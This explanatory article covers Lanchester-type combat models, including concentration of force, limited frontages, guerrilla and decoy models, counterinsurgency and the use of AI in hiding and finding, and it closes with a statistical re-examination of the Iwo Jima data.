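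*Aggregate combat modeling using high-resolution simulation* (Das, Sati and Gupta, 2026) uses the same expression for a battle between tank forces, but replaces the share of the battlefield in view with the chance that a given target is available. In this model a tank can be out of sight, visible but unnoticed, or visible and located, and the enemy can fire at it only in the last state. Hills and smoke, which also hide targets, could therefore have the same effect on the strength exponent as a larger battlefield.

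Pincombe and colleagues assume that soldiers search independently. Radios help if targets stay in view long enough for other soldiers to join in. But if enemies appear one at a time and the soldier who finds each one shoots him within a minute, no target is left for his comrades. Blue as a whole still finds enemies at a rate proportional to both sides' numbers.

The square law returns if the survivors of the force under fire close up. Fowler shows that when Red's density stays constant, so that the ground it occupies shrinks along with its numbers, finding each new target takes no longer than finding the last. Shelling also follows the square law in this case, provided that the gunners know where the shrinking area is, because each shell goes on killing as many men as before. Robinson's *An Investigation of Deterministic Lanchester-Type Equations of Warfare* (1964) describes an earlier analysis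 that, for this reason, gave defence of a fixed area and defence at a fixed density separate loss rates. An outnumbered force can therefore hold its enemy to the linear law by staying spread out as it shrinks, but if its survivors close up, the enemy's advantage starts to compound, whether or not the enemy can aim.

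## Concentration of force and limits on how much can engage

A force that spreads out to avoid fire also risks being destroyed one piece at a time by an enemy that stays together. Suppose 750 Blue soldiers fight 1,000 equally good Red soldiers, and everyone uses aimed fire. In a single battle, Red wins with 661 men left. But if Red's men arrive in two groups of 500, and Blue destroys the first group before the second arrives, Blue has 559 men left after the first fight and 250 after destroying the second group.

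### Fighting an enemy in parts

Under the square law, destroying a group of Red soldiers costs Blue exactly that group's strength, which at equal kill rates is the square of its numbers. If Red divides N soldiers into k equal groups, each group has a strength of (N/k)², and Blue pays that price k times:

k × (N/k)² = N²/k

Under the square law, 1,000 men who arrive in two equal groups, one after another, have half the strength of the undivided force, so a united force of 707 can match them. If they arrive in ten equal groups, they have a tenth of the strength, and 316 can match them.

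The effect is more striking when the smaller side has better weapons. MacKay gives the example of a force with twice its enemy's numbers but a third of its enemy's kill rate. If the larger force fights as one, it wins. If its two halves fight one after the other, the smaller force destroys both and keeps nearly 60 per cent of its men.

Under Lanchester's square law, the strength of a force that fights in separate groups is the sum of the squares of their sizes, even when the groups are unequal. Lanchester gave the example of an army of 50,000 that meets armies of 40,000 and 30,000 in turn. The two sides are equal in strength, because 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies combine first, their 70,000 men have nearly twice the strength of the 50,000. He also calculated that Britain would need about 40 per cent more ships if it kept its battle fleet in two equal halves, too far apart to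 help each other. He thought even that too few, since an enemy could beat one half, go home for repairs and come back for the other.

Splitting a force does not weaken it under the linear law. A force of N men split into k equal groups has a total strength of N^α/k^(α−1), where α is the strength exponent, so k drops out when α is 1. Blue's 750 men would beat Red's first 500 with 250 left, and Red's second 500 would then beat those 250. Red would finish with 250 men, as it would in a single battle.

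Dividing a force does no harm if the enemy divides too. MacKay points out in a footnote that two identical battles side by side must end the same way as one battle of twice the size. If 375 Blue soldiers fight 500 Red soldiers in each of two valleys, Red wins both. Dividing hurts Red only when half its force has to face all of Blue's.

Blue also needs time. With the kill rate of 0.04 from Osipov's example, the fight between 750 and 500 lasts 20.1 units of time. If the second Red group arrives after 17.3 units, Blue has 562 soldiers left and the first Red group has about 62, so the combined Red force equals Blue's. If it arrives earlier, Red wins. Blue must destroy seven-eighths of the first group before help comes, so two camps within a short march of each other are not really separate forces.

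### Nelson's plan for Trafalgar

Lanchester's main historical example was the British plan for the Battle of Trafalgar in October 1805. The British admiral, Horatio Nelson, expected to have 40 ships against 46 French and Spanish ones (*Letters and Dispatches of Horatio Nelson*). Fleets usually sailed in parallel lines and fought ship against ship. Nelson planned instead to break through the enemy's line with two columns of 16 ships and a squadron of eight, and to overwhelm the rear before the front could turn round and help, which could take hours under sail in a light wind.

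In Lanchester's analysis, the two columns attack 23 ships while the squadron of eight keeps the other 23 busy. The first two rows below are his, and the third uses the figures in the memorandum, which differ from his.

| Plan | British strength | Enemy strength | Left after a fight to the finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel lines | 40² = 1,600 | 46² = 2,116 | 23 enemy ships |
| 32 ships against 23, and 8 against 23 | 32² + 8² = 1,088 | 23² + 23² = 1,058 | 5 or 6 British ships |
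| 32 ships against 26, and 8 against 20 | 32² + 8² = 1,088 | 26² + 20² = 1,076 | 3 or 4 British ships |

Lanchester noticed that 32 is almost exactly 23 times the square root of two, the number needed to destroy half the enemy and then meet the other half on equal terms. He suspected that Nelson worked from some equivalent of the n-square law, even if he did not know the law itself.

The memorandum gives little support to that idea. Nelson assumed that twenty enemy ships would be "untouched", which leaves 26 under attack, not 23. In a marginal note, reproduced in WTJ's *Nelson's Letters and Dispatches*, he wanted the British to be a quarter superior to the ships they cut off, but Lanchester's theory calls for 41 per cent. The squadron of eight was mainly meant to break in just ahead of the enemy's centre and help capture the commander-in-chief. To hold off the leading ships, Nelson counted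 on the time they would need to turn round. He clearly understood concentration, but the match with the square root of two comes from Lanchester's choice of numbers.

The British margin is also very thin in both versions of the plan. By a rough calculation, if ships dropped out at random around the average rates, Lanchester's version would give the British a slightly better than even chance of winning, compared with about one in eight if the fleets fought in parallel lines. That is a large improvement, but it comes nowhere near guaranteeing that the British would have five ships left at the end. According to a notice in the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester Equations*, the analyst Brian McCue reworks the Trafalgar example in his book *Beyond Lanchester*. He argues that the square law is unstable, so the ending it predicts is one of the least likely.

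On the day, 27 British ships fought 33. They attacked in two columns, and the wind was so light that the front of the enemy's line stayed out of the action. Lanchester thought it "extremely doubtful" that better seamanship and gunnery could have saved the British if the fleets had fought in parallel lines. But under his own square law, the British needed a kill rate per ship only one and a half times the enemy's to break even, and the superiority in gunnery that he granted them may well have been that large. The victory is weak evidence for the law because gunnery and concentration both favoured the British.

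### Dividing a force among several battlefields

A commander who beats an enemy in parts moves his survivors from one fight to the next. Slavík and Švigler work out what he should do if he cannot move them. In their model, he knows how many enemies are on each battlefield and divides his force among the battlefields before the fighting starts. Nobody moves between battlefields after that, and each fight continues independently until one side has nobody left.

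Take Blue's 750 men and the two Red groups of 500 again, with aimed fire and equal kill rates:

| Blue's division | Red killed | Blue survivors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 375 and 375 | 339 | 0 |
| 500 and 250 | 567 | 0 |
| 750 and 0 | 500 | 559 |

An even division is the worst of the three. A force of 250 men sent against a group of 500 kills only 67 before it is wiped out, while a force of 500 kills all 500. Each additional man adds more kills than the one before, until the force is just large enough to destroy the whole group. Men beyond that number add no kills.

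Slavík and Švigler prove that a commander who wants to kill as many enemies as possible always has a best plan in which every battlefield, with at most one exception, gets either nobody or exactly the number of men needed to destroy the enemy there. If two battlefields each have some men but too few to destroy the enemy, moving a few men in at least one direction between them will either increase enemy losses or leave them unchanged. The commander can keep moving men that way until one battlefield is empty or the other has enough.

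The plan that kills the most enemy soldiers can look like a mistake. Suppose 900 Blue soldiers face 1,000 Red soldiers in one place and 300 in another. Blue could send 300 men to destroy the smaller Red force and 600 against the larger one, killing 500 in total. If it sends all 900 against the 1,000, it kills 564, but it loses every man and leaves untouched the smaller force it could have destroyed.

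Choosing which battlefields to supply is the hard part. At equal kill rates, Blue can never kill more enemies than it has men, and it reaches one kill per man only if it can find a set of Red groups whose combined size exactly equals its own. No known method can always check quickly whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total when the list is long and the numbers are large. Slavík and Švigler prove that the commander's problem is at least as hard as this check, which makes it NP-hard.

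There is also an exact method for whole numbers of soldiers, in which the number of steps grows with the size of the force and with the square of the number of battlefields. For 10,000 soldiers and 100 battlefields, it takes roughly 100 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

Other aims lead to other divisions under the square law:

| Aim | Best division |
| --- | --- |
| Win on as many battlefields as possible | Supply the cheapest victories first |
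| Lose as few men as possible, when everyone must fight | Send everyone where the fewest men are needed to win |
| Destroy every enemy and lose as few men as possible | Divide in proportion to the numbers needed to win |
| Kill as many enemies as possible for each man lost | Send everyone to the one battlefield with the best ratio |

The proportional rule gives the same result as MacKay's footnote. If 1,500 Blue soldiers have to destroy 600 Red soldiers in one place and 400 in another, they should split into groups of 900 and 600. They then finish with 1,118 men, the same number as if everyone had fought in one battle. Sending 750 to each place would leave 1,084.

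Under the linear law, dividing men among battlefields is easy. Each man sent to a given battlefield kills the same number of enemies until none are left, so the commander ranks the battlefields by that number and fills them in order, starting with the highest.

The assumptions are strict and somewhat at odds with each other. A commander who knows how many enemies are on each battlefield would probably also notice when one fight was over and want to send the survivors elsewhere. If he could, Blue's 750 would destroy all 1,000 Red soldiers, as they did at the start, whereas the best fixed division kills only 567. Red also cannot react in the model. Leaving some places empty is dangerous if Red's men there can leave to help their comrades, or if those places contain something Blue needs to protect.

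### When only part of a force can fight

Concentration also has a physical limit, because a large force may not have room to use all its men. The deployable fraction, μ, is the share of a force that can engage at one time. Atkinson and colleagues suppose that Blue has to attack along a narrow road, while all of Red's men can fight. They also assume that each Blue man who falls is replaced at once from behind, and that the men waiting can neither fire nor come under fire.

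The battle then has two stages. While Blue has men in reserve, its front line stays at μB₀ and fires at a constant rate. By the time the reserve is used up, this stage has taken 2μ(1 − μ)bB₀² off Red's strength. The μB₀ men who remain fight an ordinary square-law battle, in which they have a strength of μ²bB₀². Adding the two gives Blue's total strength:

2μ(1 − μ)bB₀² + μ²bB₀² = μ(2 − μ) · bB₀²

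So the parity condition is the usual one with Blue's side multiplied by μ(2 − μ). For 1,000 Blue soldiers at equal kill rates, that means:

| Deployable fraction | μ(2 − μ) | Red soldiers needed for an even fight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1 | 1,000 |
| One half | 0.75 | 866 |
| One third | 0.56 | 745 |
| One tenth | 0.19 | 436 |
| One hundredth | 0.02 | 141 |

If only half the force can fight at once, its strength falls by only a quarter, because the men in reserve are safe while they wait and keep the front line full. Very narrow fronts reduce strength much more. When μ is small, the factor is close to 2μ, so halving the front nearly halves the strength.

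It matters a great deal whether μ stays the same when the force grows. If a larger army finds a proportionately wider front, its strength still rises with the square of its numbers. But a road has a fixed width. If it holds 100 men, then 1,000 Blue soldiers can match 436 Reds, while 2,000 can match 624, which means that doubling the army has only slightly more than doubled its strength. A fixed ceiling of this kind brings the strength exponent down to about 1, even though everyone aims. (Human approval could put a similar ceiling on AI labour.)

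When both sides are limited, Atkinson and colleagues give each its own factor, and the factors cancel if the same fraction of each side can engage. If a pass admits only 100 men from each side, the fractions differ, because 100 is a tenth of Blue's 1,000 men but a fifth of Red's 500. Blue is then 2.1 times as strong as Red, compared with four times in the open, so riflemen in a narrow enough pass fight under nearly the same law as swordsmen.

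Atkinson and colleagues use the 1982 battle of Ein-A-Tinna as their historical case. Six Syrian tanks faced 30 Israeli ones, but the terrain forced the Israeli tanks into a single column, so the Syrians in effect fought them one at a time and won.

The formula does not quite explain that result. With μ at 1/30, the Israeli column has a strength of 59, compared with 900 in the open, but the six Syrian tanks have a strength of only 36. At equal kill rates, and with both sides able to see which tanks they had knocked out, the Israelis would still have won a fight to the finish. They would have lost 18 tanks to destroy six. No sensible commander would accept that trade, and if he gave up after losing fewer than 18, the Syrians would hold the road. Tanks lying in wait also probably hit more often than tanks driving towards them, which would help the Syrians further. So the narrow road took away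 most of the Israeli advantage, but some other factor must have decided the battle. (With so few tanks, luck alone might have done it.)

A commander with a limited front may have to choose between widening it and adding to his reserve. In the same model, a side with ten tanks, three of which can fight at once, has a strength of 51. Making room for a fourth raises it to 64, whereas adding an eleventh tank to the reserve raises it only to 57. Once more than half the force can fight, adding to the reserve is better. With six of ten tanks in action, the strength is 84. An extra reserve tank raises it to 96, and room for a seventh raises it to 91. Atkinson and colleagues show that this one-half threshold holds generally when the enemy aims and both sides will fight almost to the end. If the enemy cannot tell live targets from dead ones, adding to the reserve is always better. They also show that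 a newly arrived tank should go straight into the fight whenever there is room for it.

That last rule ignores support work. MacKay considers a force in which some units support the others, and each fighting unit's kill rate is proportional to the number of support units per fighting unit. If P of N units fight, strength is then proportional to P(N − P), which is greatest when half the force fights. Real support surely has diminishing returns, and when MacKay allows for that, the best share of fighters rises. In both cases, some units may contribute more in support than they would at the front.

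### Leaving before the end

The calculations so far let Blue fight to the last man. Loss tolerance is the share of its force that a side will lose before it gives up. If Blue withdraws when it is down to a fraction β of its initial force, and Red fights to the end, Blue's factor becomes

2μ − μ² − β²

as long as its reserve runs out before it withdraws. The men who leave take their strength with them, and that strength is the square of their number, so β appears squared.

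Atkinson and colleagues work through a case in which Blue can deploy a third of its force and will withdraw when a quarter is left. They also assume that Blue lacks damage assessment, which halves its strength again. For 1,000 Blue soldiers, the handicaps add up like this:

| Handicaps | Share of full strength | Red soldiers needed for an even fight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1,000 |
| Only a third can deploy | 0.556 | 745 |
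| Also withdraws at a quarter | 0.493 | 702 |
| Also has no damage assessment | 0.247 | 497 |

With all three handicaps, Blue needs about four times Red's kill rate or twice its numbers. If Blue can see what it has hit, it needs only about twice Red's kill rate or 42 per cent more men.

Most of the loss in this example comes from the narrow front and the wasted shots. Withdrawing when a quarter of the men remain adds very little to it, because 250 men have only a sixteenth of the strength of 1,000. Withdrawing earlier adds far more. If Blue withdraws after losing a fifth of its men, most of its reserve has not yet fought, and the factor becomes 2μ(1 − β). With a third of the men deployable, that is 0.13, so 365 Red soldiers are enough to turn back 1,000. In the open, it would take 600.

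That ratio of 1,000 to 365 is close to the old military rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such handicaps explain the rule, since attackers tend to be on the road and defenders in cover. The explanation is plausible, but the formula can produce almost any ratio with a suitable choice of μ and β, so a result near three is only weak evidence for it.

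### Dispersal that weakens and dispersal that hides

Lanchester saw that, under his law, reinforcements arriving in tiny detachments have a combined strength close to zero, however many there are, if the enemy can turn his whole force on each detachment as it comes. He thought this odd result was correct "in the open", where ten thousand weapons can fire at one man, but not for a small force that was concealed or dug in, because the larger force could not bring its weapons to bear.

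Dispersal can therefore weaken a force or protect it, depending on what the enemy can find. If Red splits into ten equal groups and Blue can find the groups and attack them one at a time with its whole force, Red keeps a tenth of its strength. Hiding makes up for this loss only if it cuts Blue's kill rate to a tenth. Hiding may also change the strength exponent, but even this simple comparison shows that scattering is a poor choice against an enemy with good information.

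A force can spread out and still concentrate its fire. Tanks hidden at wide intervals along the edge of a wood are dispersed targets, but they may all be able to fire at the same stretch of road. Spreading out weakens a force when its units cannot support each other and the enemy can reach them one by one.

A force can pass from one condition to the other during a battle. MacKay warns that if the enemy later becomes able to aim at dispersed tanks, he may be able to divide them, so they must be able to regroup quickly. How quickly depends on how long the enemy needs to destroy the nearest group. Red's second 500 men faced the same time limit.

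## Opponents that are hard to target

Hiding often protects only one side. Guerrillas in the undergrowth can see a patrol on a road and aim at it, while the soldiers fire back blindly. Neither the square law nor the linear law therefore describes the whole fight.

### Deitchman's guerrilla model

S. J. Deitchman modeled fights against hard-to-target opponents in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962) to explain why regular armies needed so many men to defeat guerrillas. In the wars between 1945 and 1962, these armies seemed to succeed only when they outnumbered the guerrillas by more than ten to one overall.

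Aimed fire on both sides could not account for this. In a guerrilla war, small groups usually fight each other rather than whole armies meeting. Suppose the regulars have four times the guerrillas' total numbers and twice their kill rate. To break even over the war, the guerrillas must kill four regulars for each man they lose. If both sides use aimed fire, that requires the guerrillas to outnumber the regulars eight to one in every local fight. Real guerrillas were winning with equal or smaller local numbers, and Deitchman proposed that they did so by ambush.

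In an ambush, Blue's soldiers have to shoot at every place where a guerrilla might be. Call these places candidates, and let C be their number. If Blue spreads its fire evenly over them while R guerrillas are alive, only a share R/C of that fire goes to a place with a live guerrilla in it:

dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB · R/C

Here b is the kill rate that Blue's soldiers would have if they could see their targets. By the chain rule, bB² falls at the rate 2brBR, as it does under the square law. R falls at the rate bBR/C, so 2rCR also falls at the rate 2brBR. The difference between the two therefore never changes:

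bB² − 2rCR = bB₀² − 2rCR₀

The parity condition is bB₀² = 2rCR₀. Blue's numbers count squared and Red's count only once.

Suppose two guerrillas lie somewhere in 1,600 square feet of undergrowth, and each exposes one square foot of himself. Soldiers firing blindly into the undergrowth have one chance in 1,600 of hitting a given guerrilla with each shot. The guerrillas can see the soldiers and hit with one shot in ten. If everyone fires equally fast, two guerrillas are an even match for 25 soldiers. Eight guerrillas would match only about 50, because doubling the number of soldiers quadruples the number of guerrillas they can match.

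That helps a large patrol, but an army has many patrols. If 20 are on the road and any of them might meet the same eight guerrillas, the army needs about 1,000 men to give each patrol an even chance. Deitchman thought that regulars could win with suitable weapons, countertactics and group sizes, and that setting their own ambushes was a powerful option. But he generally found the high overall ratios "extremely difficult to reduce".

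The model assumes that the guerrillas stay hidden while they shoot. Real ambushers reveal something about their position with every shot, so soldiers who survive the first minute have a better idea of where to aim. The equations therefore suit a short ambush better than a long siege.

### Real targets among many candidates

Atkinson and colleagues rewrite Deitchman's result so that it is easy to compare with the square law. The real-target share, σ, is the share of candidates that are real enemy units when the fight starts, or R₀/C. Putting σ into the parity condition gives:

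rR₀²/(bB₀²) = σ/2

Under the ordinary square law, the right-hand side is 1. If there are no decoys and Blue only lacks damage assessment, every candidate is real at the start, so σ is 1 and the right-hand side is 1/2, which matches the halved kill rate of the soldiers who could not tell which enemies they had already hit. Decoys and cover reduce the right-hand side further, in proportion to σ.

Suppose 100 guerrillas hide among 10,000 possible targets and the kill rates are equal. Then σ is 0.01, and B₀² must be 200 times R₀². Blue needs 1,414 troops, about 14 for each guerrilla, whereas 100 would be enough if the guerrillas were in the open.

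Both starting numbers are squared in this formula, although blind fire is supposed to produce a linear law. Atkinson and colleagues describe the result as a square law with a penalty. But the square law depends on σ staying fixed, so a guerrilla force that doubles must also double its decoys or hiding places. If the number of candidates stays the same, σ rises as the guerrilla force grows, and its starting number enters the formula unsquared, as in Deitchman's version.

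| Guerrillas | Candidates | Real-target share | Hunters needed for an even fight | Hunters per guerrilla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 1,414 | 14 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 1% | 2,828 | 14 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% | 2,000 | 20 |

The last two rows match because only the product of guerrillas and candidates matters. Adding 100 guerrillas helps Red as much as adding 10,000 decoys, so a decoy is then worth buying only if it costs less than about a hundredth as much as a guerrilla.

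The hunters' numbers are squared in every row, but their advantage does not compound during the fight. Blue loses rC/(bB) men for each guerrilla it kills. With twice as many hunters, Blue loses half as many men per kill and has twice as many to lose, so it can kill four times as many guerrillas. But its losses per kill do not depend on how many guerrillas are left. In the open, each kill reduces the losses for the next one because fewer enemies are shooting back. Here fewer guerrillas are shooting back too, but the rest take longer to hit, and the two effects cancel. Blue's losses per kill rise as it loses men.

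If 2,000 hunters go after the 100 guerrillas, with Osipov's kill rate of 0.04 on both sides, the fight runs as follows:

| Time | Hunters | Guerrillas | Hunters lost per kill at that moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,000 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1,720 | 48 | 5.8 |
| 200 | 1,580 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 400 | 1,466 | 7 | 6.8 |
| 800 | 1,419 | 1 | 7.0 |

In the open, the same 2,000 men would destroy their opponents in little more than one unit of time and lose two or three men. Slavík and Švígler note that in Deitchman's equations the number of guerrillas never quite reaches zero, whereas a losing regular force is wiped out in finite time.

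The guerrillas' advantage compounds when they are winning. Each soldier they hit leaves fewer men firing into the undergrowth, so they lose fewer of their own for each further soldier they hit.

### When information is worth more than soldiers

Hunters usually know something about where their enemy is. Atkinson and colleagues use a model that Kress and MacKay published in 2014, in which a share δ of Blue's fire goes only to live enemies and the rest goes to candidates at random. When δ is 0, this is Deitchman's model, and when δ is 1, it is ordinary aimed fire. Applied to 100 guerrillas among 10,000 candidates at equal kill rates, it gives:

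| Share of fire guided by information | Hunters needed for an even fight |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1,414 |
| 1% | 785 |
| 5% | 422 |
| 10% | 307 |
| 50% | 141 |
| All | 100 |

The first small gains in information are by far the most valuable. If one shot in a hundred is guided by good information, Blue needs only a little over half the men it would need with none, because a blind shot has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of going to a real target.

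Atkinson and colleagues compare raising δ, the share of fire that is guided, by one percentage point with raising numbers or kill rate by 1 per cent. They find that Blue should prefer more units once δ is above about 0.03, and a better kill rate once δ is above about 0.15. These thresholds apply to a force that lacks only damage assessment, so every candidate target is real at the start and even blind fire is useful. When the enemy is well hidden and only 1 per cent of candidates are real, the same equations give a threshold for numbers of almost one half. Blue then gains more from an extra percentage point of guided fire than from 1 per cent more units until about half of its fire is guided.

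The comparison leaves out the effort involved. Moving from 1 to 2 per cent might take one prisoner who talks, or years of work with informers. An earlier letter to an operations research journal, *Note on the Combat Value of Intelligence and Command Control Systems* (1964), had concluded from similar equations that better intelligence and command could have the same effect as a substantial increase in numbers.

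Poor damage assessment on both sides tends to help the weaker side. In an example from Atkinson and colleagues, the ground lets Blue use a quarter of its force at a time and Red half. Blue's relative strength falls to 58 per cent of what it would be on open ground if both sides can see what they have hit, but only to 82 per cent if neither can, because Red wastes part of its extra fire on targets that are already dead.

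### The cost of sparing bystanders

Gaver and Jacobs (1997), in *Attrition Modeling in the Presence of Decoys*, consider a peacekeeping force whose armed opponents mix with unarmed civilians. The soldiers encounter fighters and civilians in proportion to their numbers and have to decide each time whether to shoot. They may mistakenly let a fighter go or shoot a civilian.

Soldiers lose time examining people even if they never misidentify anyone. In one example, 100 fighters mix with 50 civilians, kill rates are equal, and the first side to lose 15 per cent of its force is beaten. Without the civilians, 100 soldiers would be an even match for the fighters, but with civilians present, 120 soldiers lose and 130 win. If the soldiers recognise only 80 per cent of the fighters they meet, 130 lose and 140 win.

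Gaver and Jacobs's formula also gives the number of extra soldiers needed to spare civilians in a much larger crowd. Suppose 100 fighters hide among 9,900 civilians and both sides fight to the end. A force that shot everyone it came across would need 1,000 soldiers for an even fight, and civilians would die at the same rate as fighters. A force that identified everyone correctly and spared every civilian would need 1,411. Sparing the civilians therefore takes about 41 per cent more soldiers, even though civilians outnumber fighters 99 to one.

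The soldiers need more than the 1,000 because a spared civilian goes back into the crowd, and they may stop him again tomorrow. If they could reliably mark the people they had cleared, each check would shrink the crowd left to check as much as a killing does, and the 1,000 would be enough. This holds as long as no fighter can pass himself off as someone already cleared. An identity card that guerrillas can forge would lose much of the benefit.

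A well-armed force may prefer blind fire despite the danger to civilians. Its better weapons matter more at long range, where neither side can aim, as in Lanchester's example of the machine-gunners. Bellany, in *Fighting Asymmetric Wars* (2002), concludes that a rich country sensitive to casualties has a reason to keep its distance and use artillery and aircraft, as he thought American and British commanders were doing in Afghanistan. He expected such a war to be indecisive and use huge amounts of ammunition. It would also depend on good intelligence, and when the intelligence was wrong, the victims would often be civilians, whose deaths the public at home had become less willing to accept.

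### Intelligence in counterinsurgency

Harming bystanders can also create more enemies. Kress (2014), in *Analytic Modeling of Insurgencies*, describes a model that he built with Roberto Szechtman in 2009. It adds civilian casualties, the insurgent recruits they produce, and government reinforcements to Deitchman's equations. The government destroys the insurgency quickly if its targeting is perfect, but otherwise, under what Kress calls reasonable assumptions, it can never do so and can at best contain the insurgents at a manageable size.

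A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the troops fire blindly and, for every 20 bystanders they kill, one person joins the insurgents. When one person in 21 is an insurgent, 21 deaths include one insurgent and 20 bystanders, so the insurgents lose one member and gain one. When insurgents are a smaller share than that, blind fire creates more of them than it kills. In this simple version, the government can avoid the problem by keeping slightly more than one shot in 21 guided by good information. Whether "never" is justified therefore depends on how readily people join and on whether information keeps coming in as the insurgents become scarce.

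Kress and Szechtman find that the government can end up in either of two stalemates. One involves little government violence and is fragile, since a small change in the balance of forces can bring the government down. The other involves a great deal of violence and is more stable. In 2014, Kress cited Afghanistan and Syria as confirming the prediction of containment, but the Afghan government fell in 2021 and the Syrian one in 2024. Neither country is still good evidence that containment lasts, although the model allows for such collapses.

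*Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (2011) models a country divided into regions that support one side or the other. Each side can draw military force only from regions that it controls and that support it. Kress reports that the outcome then depends on how much of the country supports each side and how well each fights, not on the initial sizes of the two forces.

Insurgents can also choose where to hide. In *Confronting Entrenched Insurgents*, Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman (2009) study a government that knows how many insurgents are in each town but may not know which buildings they are in. Their main example is the 2006 war in Lebanon. Israel outnumbered Hezbollah almost ten to one but could not find most of its fighters, and missiles kept landing in northern Israel.

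If the government has perfect information inside the towns, the insurgents do best to gather in a single stronghold. Otherwise, they do best to spread out so that the army needs as many soldiers as possible to win everywhere. With the earlier numbers, 100 insurgents in one town with 10,000 candidates are an even match for 1,414 soldiers. If 25 hide in each of four such towns, the army needs 707 soldiers per town, or 2,828 to attack all four at once. With perfect information, it would need 100 soldiers in either case.

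An army that could clear the four towns in turn, using the survivors of each fight in the next, would again need only 1,414 soldiers. Splitting up is still much better for hidden insurgents than for insurgents in the open, where four groups that fight one after another have a quarter of the strength of the whole force. Hidden insurgents lose no strength this way, because their strength is proportional to their numbers rather than to the square of their numbers.

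Kaplan and colleagues add that if the government wants to avoid killing civilians in the insurgents' towns, the insurgents have a strong incentive to live among them. This can keep the government from attacking at all, while the insurgents continue to attack the government's own civilians.

These models are better for explaining outcomes than for forecasting them. *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements* (1968), which extends Deitchman's work to small early fights, says its equations cannot predict how an insurgency will end. It recommends using them instead to check whether the casualty figures each side announces are believable.

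### Whether AI favours hiders or finders

AI could help military forces find their enemies, but it could also help those enemies hide. Burdette and colleagues count hiding versus finding as another of their four competitions, and they recommend that the American military use AI for deception. According to ScienceBlog, they expect battlefield uncertainty to persist despite AI and say it may get worse. They imagine "fog of war machines", software that continuously plans deception. The software would direct swarms of decoys, send fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. It would also briefly reveal real units at moments chosen to confuse the enemy.

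Both the idea and the phrase predate the report. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a reprint of a War on the Rocks commentary, used the phrase and argued that most of what a vast sensor network collects is irrelevant, noisy or false, and that signs of a real target are rare and ambiguous.

Poor evidence can still help the searching side a great deal. Suppose a detector flags 90 of the 100 guerrillas and 5 per cent of the other 9,900 candidates. Only about 15 per cent of the 585 flagged candidates are guerrillas, but that is up from 1 per cent of all candidates. Blue now needs about 325 hunters instead of 1,414, leaving aside the ten guerrillas the detector missed.

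Burdette and colleagues also argue that no amount of computing power guarantees an answer in time, because combining reports from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, like the problem of dividing a force among battlefields. This argument seems weak because NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst cases, and a finder needs only a good guess in the case at hand. The battlefield problem, for instance, is easy for a computer at realistic sizes. The hider would have to create difficult cases on purpose, which may be a hard planning problem too.

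Their better argument is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. If no sensor has picked up a trace of a missile launcher, more computing will not reveal it. But hunters often have more information than they can read. Kress describes a study of counterterrorism which concluded that agencies should spend more on analysis, because reports were piling up faster than analysts could deal with them. AI is well suited to clearing such a backlog.

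Other writers have rated the ability to find targets more highly. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that participants in RAND's 2017 workshops on AI and nuclear war worried about AI being too good at finding things. Faster analysis of more sensor data could convince a country that its nuclear forces were vulnerable, and that fear could push it into drastic steps even if the forces were hard to find. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, an Australian defence department paper, takes a position between these two views. It calls AI excellent at finding things in clutter, and better and much faster than people, but easy to fool.

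Deception can also carry legal risk. *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI Induced Fog of War* (Opinio Juris, 2026) raises the problem that if a fog of war machine tricks the enemy into bombing civilians, the side that ran it may share the responsibility.

The equations suggest that decoys alone are a limited defence. Quadrupling the number of possible targets only doubles the number of hunters needed, and only if the hunters have no other information. If 5 per cent of their fire is guided, 100 guerrillas never require more than 447 hunters, however many decoys they use. At 1 per cent, the limit is 1,000. A hiding force therefore gains more from stopping the last few leaks about its location than from adding another thousand decoys.

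How well a force can hide depends on what else it has to do. A missile launcher may sit silently in a forest for months, but a guerrilla band that attacks every week, or a scattered force whose units must keep communicating, gives searchers new evidence each time it does so.

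## What battles and controlled fights show

To test these models on a real battle, an analyst needs to know how many units each side had, and how many it lost, at several points during the fight. Armies have rarely kept such records, and both sides' records survive even more rarely. Either law can fit the starting and final numbers alone. If 1,000 men destroy a force of 500 and lose 300 of their own, each of the 500 must have been about twice as effective as each opponent under the square law, but only 60 per cent as effective under the linear law. Analysts have therefore followed single battles day by day, or compared many battles fought at different odds.

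### Iwo Jima

The best-known evidence for the square law comes from Iwo Jima, a Japanese island that American forces captured in February and March 1945. *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) used daily figures for American reinforcements and casualties. They show 54,000 Americans landing at first, 6,000 more after three days and another 13,000 after six. For the Japanese, Engel knew only that about 21,500 men held the island at the start and almost none were left at the end.

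*Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (Stymfal, 2022) explains how Engel calculated his kill rates. He divided total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American troop strengths over the battle, which gave 0.0106 Japanese losses per American per day. A similar calculation gave a rate of 0.0544 for the Japanese, about five times as high. Engel put these rates into the square-law equations, plotted the predicted American strength, and judged by eye that it matched the actual figures.

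Stymfal repeated the test using R², a measure of how much of the variation in the data a model accounts for. A value of 1 is a perfect fit. He also had a computer search for the kill rates that suited each law best:

| Model | R² | What the fitted kill rates imply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square law | 0.994 | A Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as an American |
| Linear law | 0.903 | The two were equally effective |
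| Logarithmic law | 0.941 | About half of the remaining Japanese fell every day |

The last model is absurd, even though all three figures look excellent. At that rate, only about 130 Japanese would have been alive after a week, but the fighting lasted five weeks. The model still fits well because it is tested only against the American curve, which gets much of its shape from the landings. By a rough calculation from Stymfal's data, even a model in which the Americans lose the same number of men every day, whatever the strength of either side, reaches an R² of 0.91.

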